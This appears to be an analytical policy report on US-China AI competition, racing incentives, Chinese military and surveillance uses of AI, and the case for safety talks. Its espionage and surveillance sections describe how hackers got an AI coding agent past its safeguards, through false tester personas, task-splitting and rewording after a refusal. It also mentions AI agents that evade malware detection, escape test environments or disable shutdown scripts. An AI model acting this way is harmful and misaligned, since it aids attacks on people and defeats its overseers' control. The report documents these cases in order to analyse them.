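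It also assumes that precautions only slow developers down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work. For example, a bank won't buy an agent that can be hijacked by instructions in a stranger's email. The discussion also included a suggestion to add a government regulator. By enforcing a minimum level of safety, a regulator would remove some of the reward for skipping precautions, but only for the teams it could reach.

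*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three sources of pressure to race: competition itself, the fact that a developer doesn't bear all the harm its system might do to others, and the developer's preference for early benefits over later ones. Only the first depends on having a rival, so a laboratory with no Chinese competitor could still take more risk than the public would want.

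### Has rivalry weakened regulation?

In Washington, opponents of AI rules often cite China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Vice President Vance as saying that only American leadership in AI can "safeguard American AI", and Google as telling the government that national security requires a "pro-innovation approach". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material. In September 2026, President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

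These examples show that people use the argument, but not how much it affects policy. Google and OpenAI would probably want light regulation even if China had no AI industry, and competition with China is a more appealing reason to give than profit. California and New York passed their laws despite the rivalry. Still, the argument is easy to make and hard to disprove, and federal testing of frontier models remains voluntary.

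More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This is close to what the race model predicts, since the company takes more precautions when it is far enough ahead. But the competitor could just as well be OpenAI as a Chinese company, so the change is better evidence about competition in general than about China.

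Rivalry can also give governments reasons to strengthen their rules. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that China needs AI legislation partly to gain influence over international rules. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. If Beijing and Washington both want other countries to adopt their standards, each has some reason to make those standards credible. So far, this incentive has affected China's published frameworks more visibly than its testing of dangerous capabilities.

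### What Beijing rejected

The clearest recent test of Chinese views on slowing down came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and said that slowing development globally would require cooperation with China. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

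Beijing responded angrily. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

In the race model's terms, Amodei wanted to reduce enmity enough for cooperation while increasing the American lead. The reaction shows how hard it is to do both. It doesn't show that Beijing would reject every slowdown, because the essay combined a slower pace with the chip restrictions China most resents. A proposal without those restrictions would be a fairer test. Even then, China would have reason to be wary, since a pause that stopped every company where it was would leave the United States ahead.

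Some influential Chinese experts do support limits. According to MIRI, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In November 2025 he and a Cambridge researcher led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Zhou Hui wants the State Council to have the legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend high-risk AI development in China.

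Senior officials have spoken in more general terms. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that one of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, and a government white paper that November repeated China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race. Such statements are easy to make, particularly for the country that is behind. Neither commits China to developing AI more slowly, and the experts' proposals are not government policy.

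### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. A country is racing, in their sense, if the goal of getting there first determines most of its decisions about AI. People who favour racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon and could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. They also assume that it matters greatly which country gets this advantage and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

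The argument for racing then has the form of a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country gets more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than this suggests. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its users want, someone could still misuse it, or a rival could start a war to prevent its use. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI can't speed them up much.

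They therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. This alone doesn't refute the argument, because 1 is still better than 0, the payoff for defeat. Racing would stop being the best response to a racing rival only if the payoff when both race fell below 0, meaning that a shared disaster was worse than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that possibility, but they are unsure what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. Their case therefore depends on their claims that the rival isn't certain to race and that a country can influence its rival's choice.

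They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. A small lead may not be enough for dominance, and a large one is hard to keep while a well-resourced government can steal a model's weights. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined state. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

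Rendall and colleagues add that a race could lead to war by mistake. Governments can't measure AI as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. A nuclear power might also be quicker to strike in a crisis if it feared that AI could locate its submarines or mobile missile launchers. A race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could be dangerous.

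Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers may need the most advanced systems to study, and that those systems could help with the research, so a slowdown would delay safety work as well. AGI could also help cure diseases, and each year of delay would postpone those cures. The most common reply is that an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could entrench its rule permanently. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have said that democracies should develop AGI first.

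This last reply is strong only if China is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't yet appear determined to do so, and the shortage of compute would make racing hard. Zhang Yaqin, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said in a lecture published in March 2026 that truly autonomous AGI was 15 to 20 years away. His forecast doesn't reveal the government's plans, though, and Chinese leaders could change course if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that Washington avoid provoking a race, seek cooperation, and improve the safety of American AI whether or not China reciprocates.

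## Which dangers come from the Chinese state's own use of AI?

Chinese officials intend some of the harm that Chinese AI could do abroad, such as tracking dissidents in Canada. Stricter rules wouldn't prevent this harm and could even help the officials, because China's 2023 measures, according to Remler, give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

*Red Lines*, Remler's report for CNAS, is the fullest account of these dangers. He divides them into three domains: kinetic (physical force), cognitive (what people believe) and economic-technological (control over resources, technologies and markets). In each domain he examines two "vectors", direct use by the state and the spread of Chinese models.

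| Domain | The state uses AI directly | Chinese models spread abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic | Stronger armed forces and cyberattacks | Hostile states and armed groups use open models |
| Cognitive | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Models carry the party's views and expose users to spying |
| Economic-technological | Dominance in strategic industries | Countries that rely on Chinese models become easier to pressure |

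Better safeguards in China could reduce some of the harm from the spread of models, such as their use by armed groups. Remler argues that governments should measure what Chinese systems can do rather than how far they trail American ones. For example, a Chinese system that identifies protesters works equally well whether or not an American company has a better one.

### What the Chinese military is buying

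China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI to analyse large amounts of data so that commanders can decide faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to detect American ships and submarines, forecast unrest from news and social media, or make deepfakes. The PLA is especially interested in software that advises officers on decisions, because it considers its officer corps weak.

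The requests show what the PLA wants, which may differ from what it has. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system, but the data doesn't include classified purchases. Remler thinks current models are better suited to intelligence analysis and planning than to combat, because large models need too much power to run on a weapon, respond too slowly over a network and are vulnerable to jamming.

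The government encourages civilian companies to supply the armed forces through a strategy called military-civil fusion, a national priority since 2017. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one AI-related PLA contract, and analysed the 338 that had won two or more. Close to three-quarters of those 338 reported no state ownership, but 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. Remler relies on this study when he writes that companies without declared state ownership made up 70 percent of all the winners, but the study's figure covers only organisations with two or more contracts.

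Private suppliers still matter to the PLA. The South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* mentions a drone maker in Chengdu that sold the PLA a full combat system. But CSET considers it unclear whether the fusion strategy led to such sales, which companies might have made anyway for the money.

The PLA can also use open models without their developers' help. Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, has filed patents for using DeepSeek's model to improve drone swarms' decisions. According to Remler, DeepSeek has not publicly responded to evidence of its ties to the military. The patents alone don't prove that it cooperated, since anyone can download its model.

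### An espionage campaign with an American model

The best-documented use of AI in Chinese cyber espionage involved an American model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

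The hackers told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. After a person chose the target, Claude mapped the network, found a flaw and wrote an exploit. A person then approved the attack, and Claude collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while its human operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

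Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But its results included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check them.

No Chinese safety rule would have prevented this campaign. Anthropic's safeguards failed at first, but the company could still ban the accounts. If the hackers switched to a downloaded Chinese model, nobody could cut off their access. Remler warned in June 2026 that Chinese models might soon be able to run such campaigns. A month later, Kimi K3 occasionally succeeded against an undefended simulated network.

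Anthropic's report explains in detail how the attacks worked, but not how the company concluded that the Chinese state was behind them. Investigators often keep such evidence secret to protect their methods, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the company.

At least one other state appears to spy this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently working for Russia, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it.

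### Surveillance and influence campaigns

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes four Chinese surveillance operations that used Claude. In one, an operator who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude organised messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and helped identify people with money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang. It also drafted messages to potential informants in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. With this help, one person could do a job that once needed a linguist and several analysts.

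Another operation involved municipal police and a local state security bureau. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could include coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. The state security bureau also asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic is more certain that these operations served the Chinese government than it is about who ran them. In the Syrian case, it has low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than a state agency.

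Influence campaigns try to change opinion while hiding who is behind them. Remler's strongest example is GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose internal documents leaked. GoLaxy used a system based on DeepSeek's model to build psychological profiles and invent online personas for campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its clients included the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister.

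It is harder to show that such campaigns persuade anyone. Anthropic described nine influence operations in 2026 and traced none of them to China. Most of the material it found in them drew little or no genuine response. But Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so a Chinese campaign that ran on a Chinese model would not appear in its report.

### Political bias in the models' answers

To measure political bias, CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and scored how far their answers in Chinese and English repeated the Communist Party's talking points. DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3 percent in Chinese and 0.9 percent in English. R1-0528, released four months later, scored 25.7 and 15.9 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. CAISI tested downloaded copies, so the bias was in the models, not in a filter on DeepSeek's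 website.

Remler's figures don't establish his conclusion that the bias deepens with each new generation of models. The sharp rise was between two versions of one model. Two later models from other companies, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next, scored about 25 and 14 percent, no higher than R1-0528 in Chinese.

The bias probably begins with companies obeying China's domestic rules. Developers have to screen their training data and train the model to give acceptable answers, and foreigners then download the same model. A student in Manila who asks about the South China Sea may see China's claims presented as settled fact without knowing why. Chinese military commentators raised a similar worry about Western models in 2023, arguing that they could subtly influence users with Western political values.

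Political training may also have unintended effects. CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics the party considers sensitive. A 50 percent increase would mean, for example, 30 flawed programs in 100 instead of 20. Training a model to avoid certain subjects could make it behave oddly whenever they come up, so the finding doesn't show deliberate sabotage.

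### Dependence on Chinese models

In early 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform popular with startups, were all Chinese. Some cost as little as a seventeenth of the price of American rivals. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, has built DeepSeek's model into its operations. Some people use Chinese models without realising it. Users of Cursor and Windsurf, two American coding tools, discovered they were using a Zhipu model when Chinese characters appeared in their code.

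Remler accepts that a startup can change models with modest effort, but switching is harder for a government ministry that has adapted a model to national data, trained its staff and rewritten its procurement rules. He fears that Beijing could use this dependence to apply pressure, as a supplier of gas or telephone equipment might.

The risk is greatest when a ministry sends its questions to a server in China, where the supplier can read them, change the model or cut off the service. A downloaded copy run locally avoids these problems. Remler correctly points out that a local copy still has the original's political bias and weaker resistance to hijacking, but a customer can test for those flaws before buying.

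Remler gives no example of Beijing threatening to withdraw a model. The export licences that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 could make such a threat easier, at least for advanced models that Chinese companies install on customers' servers abroad.

### Must companies help the security services?

The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires companies to cooperate with the security services. China's leading AI developers state in their terms that they will comply with lawful government requests for data, even when they store the data abroad. Companies elsewhere also obey lawful requests, but a Chinese company can't appeal to an independent court. In Remler's view, no Chinese company has the legal basis or political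 freedom to refuse.

Much less is publicly known about how often the authorities use these powers. Remler cites no case in which they used the intelligence law to make an AI company hand over foreign users' data or alter a model. Such an order would probably be secret, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The documented cooperation is mostly commercial. The PLA advertises for suppliers and pays them, and GoLaxy worked for military clients. The state may seldom need to compel companies if it can buy what it wants, but foreign customers with sensitive data still have to plan for compulsion.

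Chinese regulations from 2021 require organisations to report software flaws to the government before making them public, which Remler says gives the intelligence services early access to them. If the rule covers flaws that a company finds in other people's software, such as those Zhipu reported in August 2026, then as Chinese models get better at hacking, they could also give the state more ways to break into foreign computers.

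### Does *Red Lines* overstate the threat?

Some of Remler's claims go further than his evidence. In his introduction, he says that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure", but the main campaign he describes used Claude, an American model. He also gives different figures for the share of tasks that leading Chinese models solve in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. When he discusses the military, the figure is about 50 percent, and when he discusses industry, it is roughly three-quarters. He writes that Chinese developers have done nothing about biological risks, although he reports that several models from late 2025 refuse most harmful questions on biology.

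He may also overstate the party's control. CSET's doubts about military-civil fusion suggest that ordinary commerce explains some of what looks like central direction. The surveillance cases are hard to reconcile with a disciplined party-state, since police and state security staff gave an American company a detailed view of whom they were watching when they could have run a Chinese model on their own computers. This evidence suggests that the party often doesn't give companies direct orders, or that local officials don't follow a common plan, but it doesn't show that a company could refuse a direct order.

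Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has dismissed worries about Chinese models altogether, saying people should use excellent open-source models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so he isn't neutral. In an August follow-up for CNAS (2026), Remler opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, but he wanted the US government to take direct action to weaken China's AI developers.

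### What talks could change

Talks have the best chance where both governments fear the same accident. If a PLA system misread a naval exercise as the start of an attack, its advice could lead a commander to fire first, which neither side wants. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend that Washington and Beijing discuss software that advises on military decisions. They doubt the two would make binding commitments, but think talks could lead to shared norms and minimum technical standards. The two governments have already said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both also have reason to keep terrorists from getting hacking tools or help with biological weapons.

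Talks are unlikely to end espionage, which both countries practise. They are even less likely to change how the party watches its critics or what it lets models say about Tiananmen, because it believes its survival depends on both. Other governments can still limit the damage without Beijing's consent. They can warn dissidents targeted by Chinese agencies and press American AI companies to look for surveillance on their platforms. They can also test Chinese models before officials use them, and keep a second supplier.

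## Should other countries engage Chinese institutions on AI safety?

Other countries have good reason to talk to Chinese officials, scientists and companies about a few dangers that threaten everyone, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and AI agents that escape from test environments. The case for wider cooperation, including joint technical research, is weaker, because some of the knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more capable.

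The argument for engagement has five premises:

1. Some harm from AI crosses borders.
2. China can prevent some of this harm, and other countries can't do so on its behalf.
3. The Chinese government and Chinese scientists want to prevent it too.
4. Contact with foreigners can change what they do.
5. The gain in safety is greater than what the foreigners give away.

Talks about a particular danger make sense only if all five conditions hold for it. They can't all hold for the surveillance of dissidents, for example, because Chinese officials don't want to prevent it.

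### Harm that only China can prevent

AI can do harm across borders, and hackers have already used a Chinese model against organisations in many countries. Damage inside China could also spread abroad. For example, a German carmaker could run out of parts if a cyberattack shut down its Chinese suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites a warning that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did.

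Sceptics are more worried about deliberate harm than about accidents. Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he warns that Chinese cyberattacks and military and intelligence operations that use AI may soon be the largest threat to American security. His warning is a reason to expect less from talks, but it does not rule out discussing accidents.

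Only Chinese authorities can order a Chinese company to test a model or keep its weights private. Foreign governments can repair their own computer systems, and chip controls can delay a dangerous model, but neither measure makes a developer check for dangers before release. Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* argues that Chinese officials could easily adapt their review of chatbots to restrict models for safety reasons.

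China's record with other dangerous technologies is encouraging but disputed. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences that China had achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials put the growth of nuclear power before safety and that regulators couldn't keep up. Both could be right, since a country can neglect precautions for years before it has a serious accident. AI is also harder to supervise than aviation, because a plane crash is obvious while a model's ability to help with a biological attack may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

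### Does Beijing want to prevent the same harm?

For years, Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. At a meeting in 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for a regulatory body for AI safety. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) reports that a later study guide, which Xi Jinping helped edit, linked AI safety to national security.

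Research is better evidence than speeches because it takes more effort. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in the Jewish World Review. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's.

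McGuire thinks Beijing worries much more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He is probably right, but a government that cares most about catching up can still want to keep terrorists from growing a virus. His objection matters more when a safety measure would slow China down. Beijing might accept a test that delays a release by two weeks but reject a limit on compute.

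### Can contact change what Chinese institutions do?

The best evidence on this question comes from nuclear technology, where American and Chinese scientists began to cooperate in the 1970s. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that China developed a modern system of nuclear regulation through collaboration with the United States and improved its protection of nuclear materials. In June 1998, for example, specialists from both countries spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and tracking these materials.

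Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, helped start this cooperation, so he has reason to value it. China would also have wanted safe reactors even if the United States hadn't helped. The history therefore shows that contact can give Chinese institutions better methods for pursuing goals they already have, but not that foreigners can persuade them to adopt new ones.

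The Cold War offers another precedent. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. These locks stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Earlier contact between the two countries' experts helped make the sharing possible. The lack of such contact made it harder to share the locks with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured doing so.

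According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ding found that whether the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China depended on trust and on how complex the technology was. When a technology is complex, handing over the idea isn't enough. Experts from both countries have to work closely together, and each side risks revealing secrets about its own weapons.

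The same is likely to be true of AI. An American laboratory could easily advise a Chinese one to check whether its agents disable the script meant to shut them down. Helping to correct that behaviour would be more delicate, because the two laboratories might have to compare how they train their models. The nuclear cases therefore support early, modest contact between experts more than they support sharing technology. AI also has no real equivalent of the lock, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

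### What would foreigners give away?

RAND describes several ways that helping China with AI safety could strengthen it. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests, but the same method can train it to repeat party ideology. A test of a model's hacking skills can also be used to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to companies short of chips.

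Safety measures could also encourage risk-taking. The Chinese military might put a more reliable model into a weapon sooner, while the model was still prone to mistakes. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons closer to readiness if they had better locks.

Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that governments should weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. He would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can calculate such percentages in advance. RAND's advice is easier to follow. It suggests avoiding most technical subjects and discussing how to manage risks and report incidents, on which the United States could also learn from China.

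Espionage is a more serious worry. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American nuclear warhead. Four years later a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of the most advanced American warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, and said they had probably speeded up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also advised the government not to give up scientific contacts, because they could help with safety and non-proliferation.

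The cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories nevertheless ended. Their joint projects can't have been the source of the leak, because they began in 1997, two years after the informant came forward. Visits by Chinese scientists to American laboratories had started in the 1970s, so the dates don't rule those out. Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. For AI, governments could reduce this risk by holding meetings away from the laboratories and deciding beforehand what their experts may discuss.

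### How talks could reduce each risk

Talks make people safer only if they lead someone to act differently. To reduce misuse, for example, a foreign institute could show a Chinese one how to test whether a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen. If a new Chinese model failed the test, its developer could remove the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private, so that criminals couldn't download a model that would help them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did, so there is room for improvement. But the test won't reduce the risk if the developer skips it or ignores the result.

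Accidents are easier to address because no company wants to lose control of its agents. OpenAI could explain how its agents got out of their test environment, and Chinese laboratories could look for similar weaknesses in their own test environments. The laboratories wouldn't need a new law to do this, and OpenAI could leave out most of what it knows about building models. If an agent escaped anyway, a quick warning would give other countries time to disconnect vulnerable systems.

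Talks could slow a race by changing what each side expects of the other. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about their rival's precautions will assume it takes none, which gives them a reason to cut their own. He doesn't expect American officials to trust Chinese assurances, but experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. Slowing a race is probably the least reliable benefit of talks, because the leading American companies mainly race each other. In the race model, knowing that a rival is close behind can even increase the danger.

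Military escalation is a risk partly because commanders may rely too much on software in a crisis. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said this could happen unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Chinese and American officers could work through such scenarios together. For example, they could discuss what a commander should do when software reports that a group of drones is about to attack, and agree that a person must check the report before anyone fires. Both armed forces would still have to follow that rule under time pressure.

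### Three strategies

Governments could combine talks and pressure in different ways:

| | Broad engagement | Narrow talks with maximum pressure | Containment without talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments would do | Share research, compare laws and agree on joint safety measures | Discuss only safety and close the gaps in chip controls | Tighten controls and refuse to discuss safety |
| Main advantage | More researchers work on common problems | Contact continues while the American lead grows | Chinese institutions learn least from meetings |
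| Main weakness | Some shared knowledge may make Chinese AI more capable | Pressure may make Beijing less willing to cooperate | Neither side gets warnings or explanations |

Three members of Concordia AI argued for broad engagement in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*. They wanted governments and developers to discuss when to slow or pause frontier development, work together to speed up technical safety research, and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also suggests sharing AI research. Engagement on this scale could achieve more than narrow talks would, but keeping useful secrets out of it would be much harder.

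McGuire would limit talks to safety and use export controls to slow China down. He believes closing the remaining gaps in the controls, including those on chipmaking equipment, could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and would keep their promises because they feared being caught.

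Few people argue openly for containment without any talks. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that export controls are important, but a government could follow this advice and still talk to Beijing. The nuclear laboratories offer some evidence of what happens when contact ends. China continued to build up its arsenal, and American scientists lost a way to learn about a very secretive programme. Cooperation might not have slowed the build-up, but it would have given the scientists some idea of what was happening.

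Contact was also hard to restart. When the American official in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories tried to revive it in late 2003, the Chinese general responsible wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would call it legal but not beneficial, and the laboratories never resumed their work together. Experts outside government kept some contact going. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford specialists worked with Chinese agencies on the threat of nuclear terrorism from 2014 to 2020. In July 2026, the nuclear security non-profit NTI helped host a Track 2 meeting (one without officials) near Beijing because rivalry had derailed the official talks (NTI, 2026).

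Sheehan and Singer favour narrow talks too, but they don't want to wait for a larger American lead. They agree with McGuire that Washington shouldn't relax chip controls in return for promises about safety. Sheehan's reason is that AI safety takes sustained effort, and a government that pursued it only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. They disagree with McGuire mainly about how much talks can achieve while China still hopes to catch up.

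### Does Beijing use safety talks to seek technology?

McGuire's evidence is the first official US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the gravest risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer gives a similar account, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese side said it had strongly objected to the controls.

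Beijing clearly wanted chips and used the meeting to say so. But there is no sign that it obtained any technology there, and it has kept talking even though the controls have not been lifted. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 amid new friction over American chip restrictions and expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

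This is only a partial test of McGuire's strategy, because China can still buy many American chips. A House committee said Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Beijing might be less willing to talk if those sales stopped.

### Does China keep its arms-control promises?

McGuire says China's record is poor. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, but he gives no example of a broken promise. Hecker mentions "troublesome early dealings with Pakistan and possibly North Korea", but says China now promotes non-proliferation and is a valued member of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

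McGuire is more convincing when he says that China has refused substantive limits in talks with the United States. Non-proliferation mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons, so China's support for it is weak evidence that China would limit its own AI. But a government that planned to break its commitments would have less reason to refuse them, so China's reluctance to sign could mean that it takes them seriously.

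China's record also matters less for some forms of cooperation than for others. China could gain an important advantage by secretly breaching a limit on training compute, but it would gain little by ignoring a test that foreign experts had explained. Ignoring the test would also leave the other countries no worse off than before, provided the test itself revealed no sensitive information.

In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. McGuire considers this agreement "a class of one", because he doesn't think either country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the two governments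 put this into practice, it would disprove McGuire's claim. So far the new agreement barely weakens his claim, because VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included it, and because "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

### Would China bargain only from far behind?

The early nuclear age suggests that a wide lead may not bring the weaker side to an agreement, and can make it distrust the stronger side's offer. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, attribute the refusal to a belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible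 only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

McGuire thinks that if China were far behind, it would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on American AI. That is possible, but it is unclear why the United States would agree. It would have much less to gain from a bargain with a two-year lead than with an eight-month one, and American companies would resist giving up the advantage.

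Maximum pressure could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that "safety" is another name for holding China back. In the race model, greater hostility can cancel the benefit of a longer lead. Still, however Beijing reacts, tighter chip controls could give defenders more time before downloadable Chinese models catch up. This is a better argument for the controls than the hope that they will make China negotiate.

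McGuire's own historical example suggests a different cause. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Nine months later they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. McGuire argues that Chinese leaders have never had such a scare and therefore feel less responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

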